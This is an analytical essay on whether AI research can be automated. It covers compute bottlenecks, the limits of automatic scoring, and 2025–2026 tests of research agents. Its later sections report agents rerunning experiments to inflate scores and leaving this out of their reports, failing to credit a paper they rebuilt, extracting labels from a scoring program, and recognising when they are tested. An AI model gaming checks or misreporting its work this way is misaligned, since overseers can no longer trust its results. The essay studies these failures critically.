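Readers challenged this in the comments on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. One pointed out that the number of near-frontier experiments may have held steady within each company, because a company that spends a hundred times more on a model can also spend a hundred times more on experiments. Davidson thought frontier runs had grown faster than companies' total compute, but was not confident. He also acknowledged that experiments that must run one after another would remain a limit to some extent, however much compute a company had. Forethought suggests elsewhere that better algorithms could shorten these experiments, as they have made training more efficient in the past.

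He also argues that AI developers need only one way to make progress without large experiments. They might achieve a lot by improving the tools and prompts around a model, or by having models produce better training data. The objection holds only if developers lack the compute for every such approach.

### Substitutes or complements

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as when a farmer can clear a field with either one large machine or many labourers. They call them complements if each is of little use without the other, like buses and bus drivers. Research labour and compute are substitutes to the extent that careful thought can replace training runs, and complements to the extent that every new idea needs a run of its own.

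The standard formula for this is

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of progress in AI software, $K$ is compute, $L$ is research labour, and $\alpha$ sets the relative importance of compute and labour. The number $\rho$ describes how easily one can replace the other. If $\rho$ is negative, compute and labour are complements, and the pace of progress has a ceiling however much labour a company adds. With $\alpha$ at one half and today's compute and pace both set to 1, the ceiling is $2^{-1/\rho}$.

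Epoch AI used an estimate from American manufacturing, where $\rho$ for labour and capital is about −0.4. If AI research worked the same way, even an unlimited number of perfect researchers could make progress only about six times faster. The limit would be 32 times if $\rho$ were −0.2 and 1,024 times if it were −0.1, so the conclusion depends heavily on the value of $\rho$, which nobody had measured for AI research.

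Davidson doubts that the manufacturing figure applies to machine learning research. Economists usually estimate $\rho$ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital roughly doubles, whereas automated research might multiply labour many thousands of times. The estimates also describe what happens when a firm hires more workers, not when its workers become more intelligent or think faster. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to use whatever they have most of, and estimates of $\rho$ are closer to zero. Researchers can also test an idea on a model a hundredth of the size, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

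These are good reasons to distrust the borrowed number, but we can't derive a better one from them. Davidson's own range is −0.2 to 0. It rests partly on his judgement, after talking to AI researchers, that a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible. He estimates a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as a software gain equivalent to 100,000 times more training compute, achieved in under a year without new hardware.

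### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the relationship directly at AI companies. They collected 27 company-years of data on staff, wages, GPU prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$ (where $\rho = 1 - 1/\sigma$), which is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Compute and researchers are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

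In one model, the input is raw compute. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies responded by buying so much of it that wages fell as a share of their research costs. The estimate of $\sigma$ is 2.58, so labour and compute look like strong substitutes.

In the other model, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. Although each GPU-hour became cheaper, frontier models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. For example, if the price of a GPU-hour halves while the largest run grows tenfold, an experiment of a given relative size costs five times as much. Companies shifted their spending towards these experiments, whereas they should have shifted it towards people if people could replace the experiments. The estimate of $\sigma$ is −0.10, which is not statistically different from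 zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two models therefore disagree about which price fell. Davidson and the sceptics have the same dispute, and the data cannot settle it. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed steady over time, but nobody has shown that it did. Denain and Wu's later figures for OpenAI imply that it spent about nine dollars on other research computing for every dollar on final runs, though Denain and Wu may separate research from training differently.

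The first estimate is fragile too. It drops from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They do not choose between the models. The raw-compute model has better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result.

Later work has not resolved the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive but still lists compute bottlenecks among the best evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour in research, but leaves the limit on experiments to future work.

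Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that experiments would now improve the evidence most. A company could randomly vary how much labour and compute its teams receive and compare their progress, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone produced roughly half the gain of doubling both, labour and compute would be close to perfect substitutes. If doubling the researchers alone produced almost no gain, a company's AI agents would spend most of their time waiting for GPUs.

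## The case that good research cannot be checked automatically

Some objections to early automation would remain even if agents had unlimited GPUs. A lower loss, over any number of runs, would not show whether document order was worth studying, whether it caused the gain, or whether the gain extends to other kinds of text. Researchers settle such questions by judgement, and some critics doubt that any automatic check can replace that judgement.

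### Narayanan's argument

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, raised this objection in a July 2026 keynote at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he observes that AI is still much better at verifiable tasks than at unverifiable ones. A program can time a model and count the operations it uses, so he thinks automated research could soon greatly improve speed and efficiency. But scientists do not understand human creativity well enough to write a clear test for it, so a company has no score for training a more creative agent.

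An announcement that an AI system had "built its own successor" could therefore mean very different things. A language model might suggest hundreds of changes to the network or the data, while a program tests them all and keeps those that raise the score. Narayanan calls this "glorified hyperparameter search". Hyperparameters are the settings that researchers choose before training, and programs have long been used to search for good ones. Or the system might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world whose ideas improve AI, since companies also build on work done elsewhere. A company could get faster, cheaper models from the first kind of system without gaining a new source of ideas.

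Narayanan offers hypotheses about why models may lag in creativity. People seem to build their concepts from a small number of reusable parts, and they improve those concepts while working on a problem, so they can sleep on it and come back better at solving it. Today's models cannot do this. His group is testing automated research by giving agents a few thousand dollars and a machine learning problem that a human team has written up but not yet published. The agents cannot look up the answer, and the test relies on people who have thought about the problem for months to judge the result.

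Later in the talk, Narayanan says that benchmarks make reviewing quicker, because a paper that beats the best known score is probably a good one, but that they also draw researchers towards questions a benchmark can settle. Agents trained on scores would presumably pursue the same kinds of questions faster. Narayanan expects people to spend less time building systems and more time evaluating them. He suggests that evaluation might deserve around half of a conference like ICML, though he admits he is guessing at the number. He also opposes automatic peer review because he thinks AI systems should not decide where the field goes, an objection that would apply even if they were excellent reviewers.

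### How a good score can mislead

A search can overfit without any cheating. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a paper on how quickly agents operate computers, used a coding agent to search for the best way to choose 32 of 107 tasks and estimate a model's full score from them. After each attempt, the agent learned how large its error was on six known models. Over 34 candidate methods, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error went from 3.90 points to 4.00, because the agent had fitted its method to the peculiarities of the first six.

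Overfitting is less common than this example suggests. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave agents eight machine learning tasks and let them see only their scores on a validation set, the data used to compare candidate models. Performance on hidden data tracked those scores on all eight tasks. They attribute this to good methods having short descriptions. A new agent that received only a 32-token summary and the training data came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short cannot encode the quirks of thousands of validation examples.

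They also limited the feedback to a single bit, which told the agent whether its latest model was the best so far. The agents did about as well as before. If such feedback could have led an agent to any of $N$ models, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the accuracy on $n$ validation examples is within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true accuracy. With 5,000 examples and the values of $\delta$ that Bertran and colleagues use, $\varepsilon$ is 2.4 percentage points for the first model. It is still only 4.7 points for the seventh improvement in 50 attempts, when $N$ is about 14 million. With six examples, the formula would allow an error of nearly 70 points for the very first model, which helps explain why a search scored on six models went so wrong. Access matters too. When the researchers let agents read the validation data and told them to maximise the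 score at all costs, 38 of 102 recorded results were more than 10% better on that data than on hidden data.

Small tests also leave a lot to chance. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition that many researchers use as a benchmark, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Take a model with a 30% chance of solving each question. Its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of

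$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{30}} \approx 0.084$$

or 8.4 points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The gains that several papers had reported for new training methods fell within the ordinary variation of the model they started from. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), the results of 30 repeated runs overlapped so much that comparing one run of each model could reverse their ranking. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs. That is affordable for a finished model, but much less so when each repeat means training another one.

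A fair comparison also needs a strong baseline, the existing method that a new one has to beat. Most developers train models with AdamW, an optimiser, which is a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Many papers claim that a replacement trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW as carefully as ten rival optimisers. They took a training recipe that many of those papers had copied and changed only the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments. This made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, so a new optimiser could have looked twice as fast as AdamW only because AdamW was poorly tuned. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned version, and on the largest models tested the speedup fell to about 1.1 times.

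*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, lists nine groups of AdamW settings that need tuning and calls for giving each optimiser a comparable tuning budget. An agent rewarded for beating AdamW gains nothing from tuning AdamW well, so someone else has to insist on it.

A gain can pass all these checks and still disappear in actual use. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* says the important question is "which line went up". It mentions ChatGPT's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, known as sycophancy, and the case of Meta's Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. People may vote for a flattering answer and be worse off for following it. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), large companies also had an advantage on Chatbot Arena because they could submit many versions of a model anonymously and keep the best.

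Hidden tests, repeated runs and tuned baselines are routine precautions, and an agent could learn to take them. Choosing which metric to improve is harder to reduce to a routine, because someone first has to say what the model is for. Even the routine precautions are often missing from automated research. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research. The developers of 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. The developers of 38% also reported some check that their system's ideas were new, though Ding and colleagues are less sure of this figure because two people classifying the same systems agreed on it less often.

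### Waiting to see who uses a method

If scores are unreliable, researchers can wait to see whether their colleagues adopt a technique. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that the only ultimate measure of a technique is whether other people use it or build on it in the long run. Optimisers fit this view. Wen and colleagues found that large developers had mostly stayed with AdamW despite years of impressive claims for faster optimisers. The notable exception was Kimi K2, a Chinese model trained with a variant of the Muon optimiser. Muon was also among the fastest in Wen and colleagues' own careful comparison, so the developers' choices were a better guide than the published speed-ups.

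Adoption is a poor reward for training an agent, though, because it takes months or years. If an agent were rewarded only when a company used its new method in the next frontier training run, it might get a handful of rewards a year, far too few for reinforcement learning. The company has to reward something it can measure sooner, such as a benchmark score or a reviewer's opinion, and the agent learns to score well on the benchmark or please the reviewer. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that agents trained on predicted human opinions of their research are likely to produce work that looks good but is of little use.

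Adoption is not a perfect measure either. Groups of researchers can lead one another into specialities that matter to nobody else, and their citations of one another will make the work look important. A company may also ignore a good method because trying it in a frontier training run is too risky. Adoption still provides evidence that a benchmark cannot, because the people who take up a method have their own problems to solve and lose time if it fails.

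### Easy to score, hard to score

These difficulties affect some parts of machine learning much more than others. An engineer can measure how fast a model runs, or give it programming problems and run the code it writes. Researchers have no comparable test for whether the model would stay honest when it isn't monitored, or whether they have correctly explained why it learned something.

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, concludes that automation will favour capability research, which makes models more able, over alignment research, which tries to make them act as people intend. One reason is that progress in capability research is easier to score. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for a model to repair, gave developers a score to improve, and the best models went from around 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Researchers have no such measure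 of corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, and they do not fully agree on how to define it.

Models can also recognise tests. Lermen cites Anthropic's examination of Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity, which found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 29% of transcripts, although it said so in only about 1%. A model that behaves well only during tests would get an excellent safety score. Lermen thinks capability scores are less vulnerable to this problem because a model cannot fake high performance. That overstates their reliability, since an agent can exploit a faulty test of its code, but really solving a hard problem does demonstrate capability.

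In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI add that most sciences recover from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. But if a company wrongly concludes that a very capable model is safe and deploys it, the mistake could be exposed by a catastrophe. Researchers therefore have to infer how the model will behave from indirect evidence, such as tests on weaker models, and combine that evidence into a single estimate of the risk.

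Combining evidence can lead to a wrong conclusion even when every study is carefully done. Suppose ten studies all find a model safe, and each has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is $0.2^{10}$, about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. Scoring each study separately would not reveal this problem. Bowkis and colleagues think agents would make it worse, because copies of one model share blind spots, and training on human approval mainly removes the errors that people notice.

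Some alignment problems can be scored, and agents do well on them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, and had agents develop training methods to reduce each one, scored on three to five benchmarks. For every failure, the top-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had not seen. On the seven failures for which experienced safety researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. However, the human researchers could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

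This narrows Lermen's claim without refuting it. Chen and colleagues point out that a new or rare failure has no benchmark, so agents have nothing to improve against. They also expect some failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each test slow, and they worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, by contrast, argues that most steps in safety research are no harder to evaluate than those in other fields, except the last, which is judging whether the work will help make a superintelligent system safe. That is a fair description of the daily work, but the last step is also the purpose of the research.

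### Can agents learn judgement?

Anthropic suggests that models may acquire judgement, as they learned to explain jokes. This assumes that judgement either emerges from practice on other tasks or has its own training signal. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* explains how the first might happen. A company without a formula for a perfect paper could still train agents in habits that help in any research, such as checking their work, making predictions and questioning their assumptions, and hope that the habits carry over to problems nobody can score. Human researchers learn without writing hundreds of papers and waiting for verdicts on each. AI companies also have a commercial reason to solve the problem, because poor judgement limits what agents can do in almost every field.

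Bowkis and colleagues doubt that success at tasks like writing is good evidence for this. Writing has no exact scoring rule, but people can reliably tell good writing from bad, so their opinions make a sound reward. The same seems true of explaining jokes, since most people can tell whether an explanation is right. But experts are often wrong about whether a line of research will matter in three years, so training an agent on their opinions would also teach it their mistakes.

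A company also can't easily find out whether good habits have carried over to problems it has no way to score. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research that people completed after the agents' training data ends, so that the examiners know the outcome but the agents don't. Narayanan's test with unpublished papers is similar. Such tests can show whether an agent can solve a problem that people chose, or predict how a project turned out. They provide less evidence about problems that nobody has thought of, and little about safety questions that nobody has answered. A later section covers measurements of agents' taste so far.

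### Leaving judgement to people

Anthropic's other reply is that people could keep setting directions while agents did everything else. If people do a share $s$ of the work and agents do the rest instantly, the speed-up is at most $1/s$. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work, and even at 9%, the maximum speed-up would be about 11 times.

Narayanan reaches a very different number for software engineering. He estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build and delivering it, which includes understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. If agents did the coding instantly and people did everything else, the work would go at most 1.5 times as fast. His estimate is rough and concerns software rather than research, but it reflects a disagreement about which work is left to people. Anthropic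 counts mainly choosing the direction, while Narayanan also counts checking and understanding what the agents produce.

Anthropic's reply also assumes that humans' share of the work stays small as output grows. Suppose a researcher spends two hours of a 40-hour week judging results. Judging twenty times as many would fill the whole week. If mistakes became harder to find and each result took twice as long to judge, ten times as many would fill it. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents could produce about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 full-time researchers could read about 100 million words. Nobody needs to read every token, but deciding what to read, or whether to trust an AI's summary of it, also takes judgement.

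Even if people could keep up, the speed-up would be uneven. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that agents trained only on narrow, checkable tasks would still need people to choose the questions and metrics, and would probably accelerate capability research somewhat more than safety research. Models could then become faster and more capable as quickly as the agents could work, but deciding whether those models were safe enough to use would still have to wait for people.

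## What AI agents achieve when success is a measurable score

Even critics of early automation expect agents to do well once people have chosen the problem and the score. But scored jobs vary widely, from making one short program run faster to inventing a training method that nobody has published. Tests from 2025 and 2026 cover most of this range. Agents mostly did worse on more open-ended jobs, with one large exception.

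### Speeding up a small training program

The narrowest test is one Anthropic repeats for every model it releases. The model, working as an agent, is given code that trains a small language model on a CPU and must make it run as fast as possible. The new code must pass the same correctness checks as the original. The agent rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Clark lists the average speed-ups, and the table shows how long a job that originally took an hour would take with each.

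| Model | Date | Average speed-up | New time for a one-hour job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9 times | 21 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 times | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30 times | 2 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52 times | 1.2 minutes |

Anthropic expects a skilled researcher to need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, cutting the one-hour job to 15 minutes. Claude went from below that level to 13 times that level in eleven months. The human estimate covers at most a day's work, so it doesn't show how much faster a person could make the code given a month.

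Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a speed-up of real training. The number depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and untuned code leaves much more room for improvement than production code. OpenAI says that its model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels used to serve OpenAI's models, and that this and the model's other kernel improvements cut serving costs by 20%. That is equivalent to 1.25 times as much output per dollar, which is still a large saving given OpenAI's computing bills. OpenAI also had to invest in tools to check that the new kernels were correct.

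People who work with agents also do better on this kind of task when the model is better. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a fine-tuning script. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a later Anthropic model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment compared only these two models, so it does not show how either group would have done without AI.

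### Keeping whatever lowers the loss

In a speed test, the program has to produce the same result at the end, and only the time may change. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a small open-source project from March 2026, also lets the agent change what the model learns. A person writes the instructions in a text file and starts the agent, which then repeats five steps:

1. It reads the training program and the results so far, and picks a change to try, such as a different learning rate or a deeper network.
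2. It edits the training program.
3. It trains a small language model for exactly five minutes on one GPU.
4. It reads the model's score on unseen text, which comes from code that the agent may not edit.
5. If the score improved, it keeps the change and builds on it. If not, it restores the previous version.

At five minutes a run, the agent gets through about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred in a night. The fixed time makes very different changes comparable. A bigger network has to prove itself in the same five minutes as a small one, although it will see less text in that time. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text. With $L$ for the loss per token, as before, and a test text of $T$ tokens and $B$ bytes,

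$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{T}{B}\cdot\frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

Dividing by bytes lets the agent change how the program cuts text into tokens without distorting the comparison.

The rule in the last step is simple but crude. If the agent runs each version only once, it will sometimes keep a change that scored better by chance. It will also drop a change that helps only in combination with another, unless it tries both together. The search finds the best recipe for five-minute runs on one GPU, but that recipe may not suit a much larger model. The next section covers this problem.

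*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea with teams of agents. Each agent specialised in one part of the training recipe, such as the optimiser or the network design, and all of them could read a shared record of earlier attempts, scores and crashes. After people set up the tasks, the agents ran 1,197 trials on three problems without human intervention.

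| Task | Score to improve | Start | Best result | Change | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Bits per byte of a model that fits in 16 megabytes and trains in ten minutes on eight GPUs | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | −0.81% | 900 |
| NanoChat-D12 | Benchmark score of a small language model trained on a fixed budget | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | +38.7% | 200 |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | Seconds to train an image classifier to 96% accuracy | 26.36 | 25.15 | −4.59% | 97 |

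The agents improved all three recipes, but by very different amounts, probably partly because their starting points differed. For Parameter Golf, they started from the best public entry in an open contest. Earlier contestants had already cut the score from 1.2244 to 1.0810, and the agents' further cut was about 6% as large. For NanoChat-D12, they started from the standard recipe. In one sequence of trials there, an agent found that the program used a slow version of attention, the operation that lets a token draw on the tokens before it. Fixing this freed time within the budget, and later agents used it to train on more text, which raised the score.

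Only 45 of the 1,197 trials produced an improvement, about one in 27. Another 592 ran properly but improved nothing, and the remaining 560 crashed, broke a size or time limit, or missed the required accuracy. The agents could keep going despite so many failures because one Parameter Golf trial takes only about 1.3 GPU-hours of training.

The returns also shrank quickly. The first 200 Parameter Golf trials lowered the score by 0.73%, and the next 700 added only another 0.08 percentage points. In comparison runs of 200 trials each, Ning and colleagues found that a single agent with no speciality lowered the score by 0.52%, and ten such agents lowered it by 0.60%. When the agents could not see the record of earlier trials, the gain fell to 0.33%, less than half of the 0.73% that the specialists achieved with it. The agents were therefore learning from their results, unlike a blind search over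 settings. They learned to choose and combine known techniques, and Ning and colleagues say that none of the proposals was as new in structure as the original transformer.

### Turning a raw model into a useful one

PostTrainBench gives the agent a larger piece of a real researcher's job. The agent receives a benchmark and a model that has had only its first, general training. Within a limited computing budget, the agent has to train the model further so that it scores as high as possible on the benchmark. The test covers four small models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven benchmarks, whose subjects include mathematics, programming, and health.

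The agents are compared with a strong human baseline, the finished post-trained versions that the companies behind these small models released themselves. Those versions average 51%, while the best agents as of April 2026, running on Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored 25% to 28%.

The agents achieved about half the human teams' score, which Clark describes as about half the improvement that people achieve. The share of the improvement depends on what the untrained models would have scored. If that was 10%, the agents gained at most 18 points and the human teams gained 41, so the agents achieved at most 44% of the human gain. A company's team also has far more time and computing than an agent, but it has to produce one model that does well at everything, while the agent has to do well on only one benchmark. So the result does not show how the agents would compare with one researcher under the same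 limits.

Finding a training recipe is much harder than running one. The Decoder reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, on its own. The researcher gave Sol a vague prompt, but did ask it to find the right training configurations, choose suitable GPUs, launch the training script and check that everything was running. OpenAI's staff had presumably written most of the contents of those configurations. This automation is valuable, and it belongs with the cases in which agents carry out experiments that people specify.

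### Supervising a stronger model

The exception to the pattern is the Anthropic project mentioned earlier, in which agents chose their own experiments to study whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes it in detail. The problem is a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A model with half a billion parameters labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a model with 4 billion parameters has to learn from those labels without copying the mistakes. In the main version of the task, each example is a pair of chatbot answers, and the label records which one is better.

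The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A - A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{true}} - A_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $A$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, $A_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's own accuracy, and $A_{\text{true}}$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. For example, if $A_{\text{weak}}$ is 60% and $A_{\text{true}}$ is 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means the strong model reaches 64.6% accuracy, and a PGR of 0.97 means it reaches 79.4%.

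Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which scored 0.23. Nine agents running on Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour.

The agents worked in parallel, each on its own machine, and shared their findings and code through a forum. Most of their methods were simple. One method, which had a PGR of 0.68, first trains the strong model on the half of the examples that the weak model is most confident about, and then on all of them at half the learning rate. Like the document-order project, it changes the order of the training data and the size of the adjustments together.

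The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 makes the agents look better than a fair contest would, for three reasons. The two people tuned methods that others had invented, while the agents could invent new ones. If the people worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours in total, a seventh of the agents' time. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which made the test data more like practice data.

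Besides the problem and the score, people gave each agent a different, loosely worded research direction. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues left this out, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, made slower progress and finished with a lower score. Giving the agents detailed ideas in advance also worked less well than giving them loose directions, because they wasted time on many ideas that sounded sensible but failed in practice. Nine copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas, so adding copies adds less variety than adding people would.

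The methods only partly carried over to other problems. The best one also worked for judging mathematical answers and computer code. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code, where it could not rely on the strong model's guesses. The researchers also tried a method with a PGR of 0.78 on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and gained half a percentage point, which is within the noise. They suspect they had not found the right way to draw out the larger model's preferences, so this single attempt is only weak evidence that the method cannot work at that scale.

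Even with these deductions, the agents' success is surprising given the PostTrainBench results. They devised new methods for a problem on which existing ones did poorly, and closed most of the gap on the data they were given.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI designed InnovationEval to test whether agents can do a whole research project, from the idea to the finished method. The evaluators choose a recent paper that presents a useful new technique, find models whose training ended before the paper came out, and check whether those models can invent something equally good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results.

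The paper they chose introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that fails a programming problem learns little more than that it failed. SDPO gives the model feedback on its failed attempt, such as an error message, so the model can identify which parts of its answer it should have written differently. Training then teaches it to write that way without the feedback.

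Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked for a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The agents had no internet access and had to go through the whole research loop themselves. Epoch then compared each agent's gain with the gain from SDPO:

$$\text{share of the human gain} = \frac{S_{\text{agent}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}{S_{\text{SDPO}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}$$

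Fable 5's technique did not improve on the baseline. Sol's achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO, on a generous reading. But Sol's method also made training much slower, so it should be compared with what the baseline could have reached in the same time. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded the part of the gain that came from rerunning experiments, Sol's share fell to 15%. For example, if the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, Sol's score would drop from 53.5 to 51.5. Even the remaining gain seems to have come from copying methods that Sol already knew.

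The agents' reports were misleading too. When progress stalled, both agents repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best result, so a better score could be due to luck, as in the search over 100 document orders. Both agents noted in their logs that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the scores, and Sol's report left them out. Both reports also described the agents' new mechanisms at length, although these had little effect, and the reports barely acknowledged the earlier work that the mechanisms were based on.

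Owen and Bye then tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Both showed signs of remembering it. Astra got the highest score of all by rebuilding part of SDPO. Its report did not mention SDPO, although Astra had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO, gave up after several experiments went badly, and presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty. In a separate experiment, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the score in the paper.

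Giving the agents the idea for SDPO helped, at least in Astra's case, but they still had difficulty turning it into a method that worked as well as the original. This suggests that they had not failed only because they could not think of the idea. Agents are very good at reproducing a paper's results when they are given its code and data. Opus 4.5 scored 95.5% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of this task, in December 2025. The task is easier because the code contains decisions that the paper leaves out, such as settings, the order of operations, and fixes for problems that the researchers met on the way.

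### How much one paper can show

InnovationEval so far uses only SDPO as its standard, and SDPO may be unusually hard or easy to match. The test is also severe because SDPO worked well enough to publish. Many research groups tried to improve post-training at around the same time, and most of their ideas presumably achieved little. An average human team with the same 3,000 GPU-hours and instructions might also have failed to match SDPO. The 15% figure therefore comes from comparing an agent's attempt with a human success. A typical human attempt would be a fairer standard for deciding whether agents could replace researchers, though the successful paper is the right one for deciding whether they could already supply the ideas that advance the field.

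Agents also fell short in other tests on open research problems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which uses the design Narayanan described, agents had six days to work on the research questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a benchmark of 25 machine learning research problems. Agents have twelve hours and must design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the benchmark's target.

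On 18 engineering and scientific tasks, *InnoGym* measures how far an agent's approach improves on the best known solution and, separately, how much it differs from earlier approaches. InnovationEval combines the two. Some agents produced new approaches, but these were not robust enough to yield much improvement. The models that knew about SDPO likewise had an idea but could not make it work well enough.

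Owen and Bye stress how fast the models are improving and think models from a year earlier would have done far worse. They plan to repeat the test with more papers. Epoch can use each paper only until new models have been trained on it, so it will need a steady supply of new ones.

### Scores that agents can cheat

The case for early automation assumes that scores can replace expert judgment. The agents' behaviour in these tests weakens that assumption, because an expert has to check any score that an agent can manipulate.

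Wen, Qiu and colleagues had tried to make their tasks resistant to reward hacking. They removed the correct labels from the agents' machines and balanced the data so that simple patterns would not give the answers away. The agents still found four ways around the problem:

- They found shortcuts in the data. The most common answer to a mathematics problem was often the right one, so an agent could ignore the weak model altogether.
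- They trained with many random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, and kept the luckiest model. They then used it to train the next generation and repeated the process.
- They extracted correct labels from the scoring program. An agent changed its answer to one test question, left all the others alone, and looked at whether the score went up.
- They ran the computer code that they were supposed to judge, and so found out directly whether it worked.

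None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With a looser limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully.

Some of these methods are worse than others. Running code is a sensible way to find out whether it works, and it counts as cheating here only because the researchers wanted to study supervision by a weak model. Picking lucky seeds is a common fault in human research. The problem for automation is that a score does not distinguish between these methods, and only someone who knows the experiment's purpose can tell which ones defeat it.

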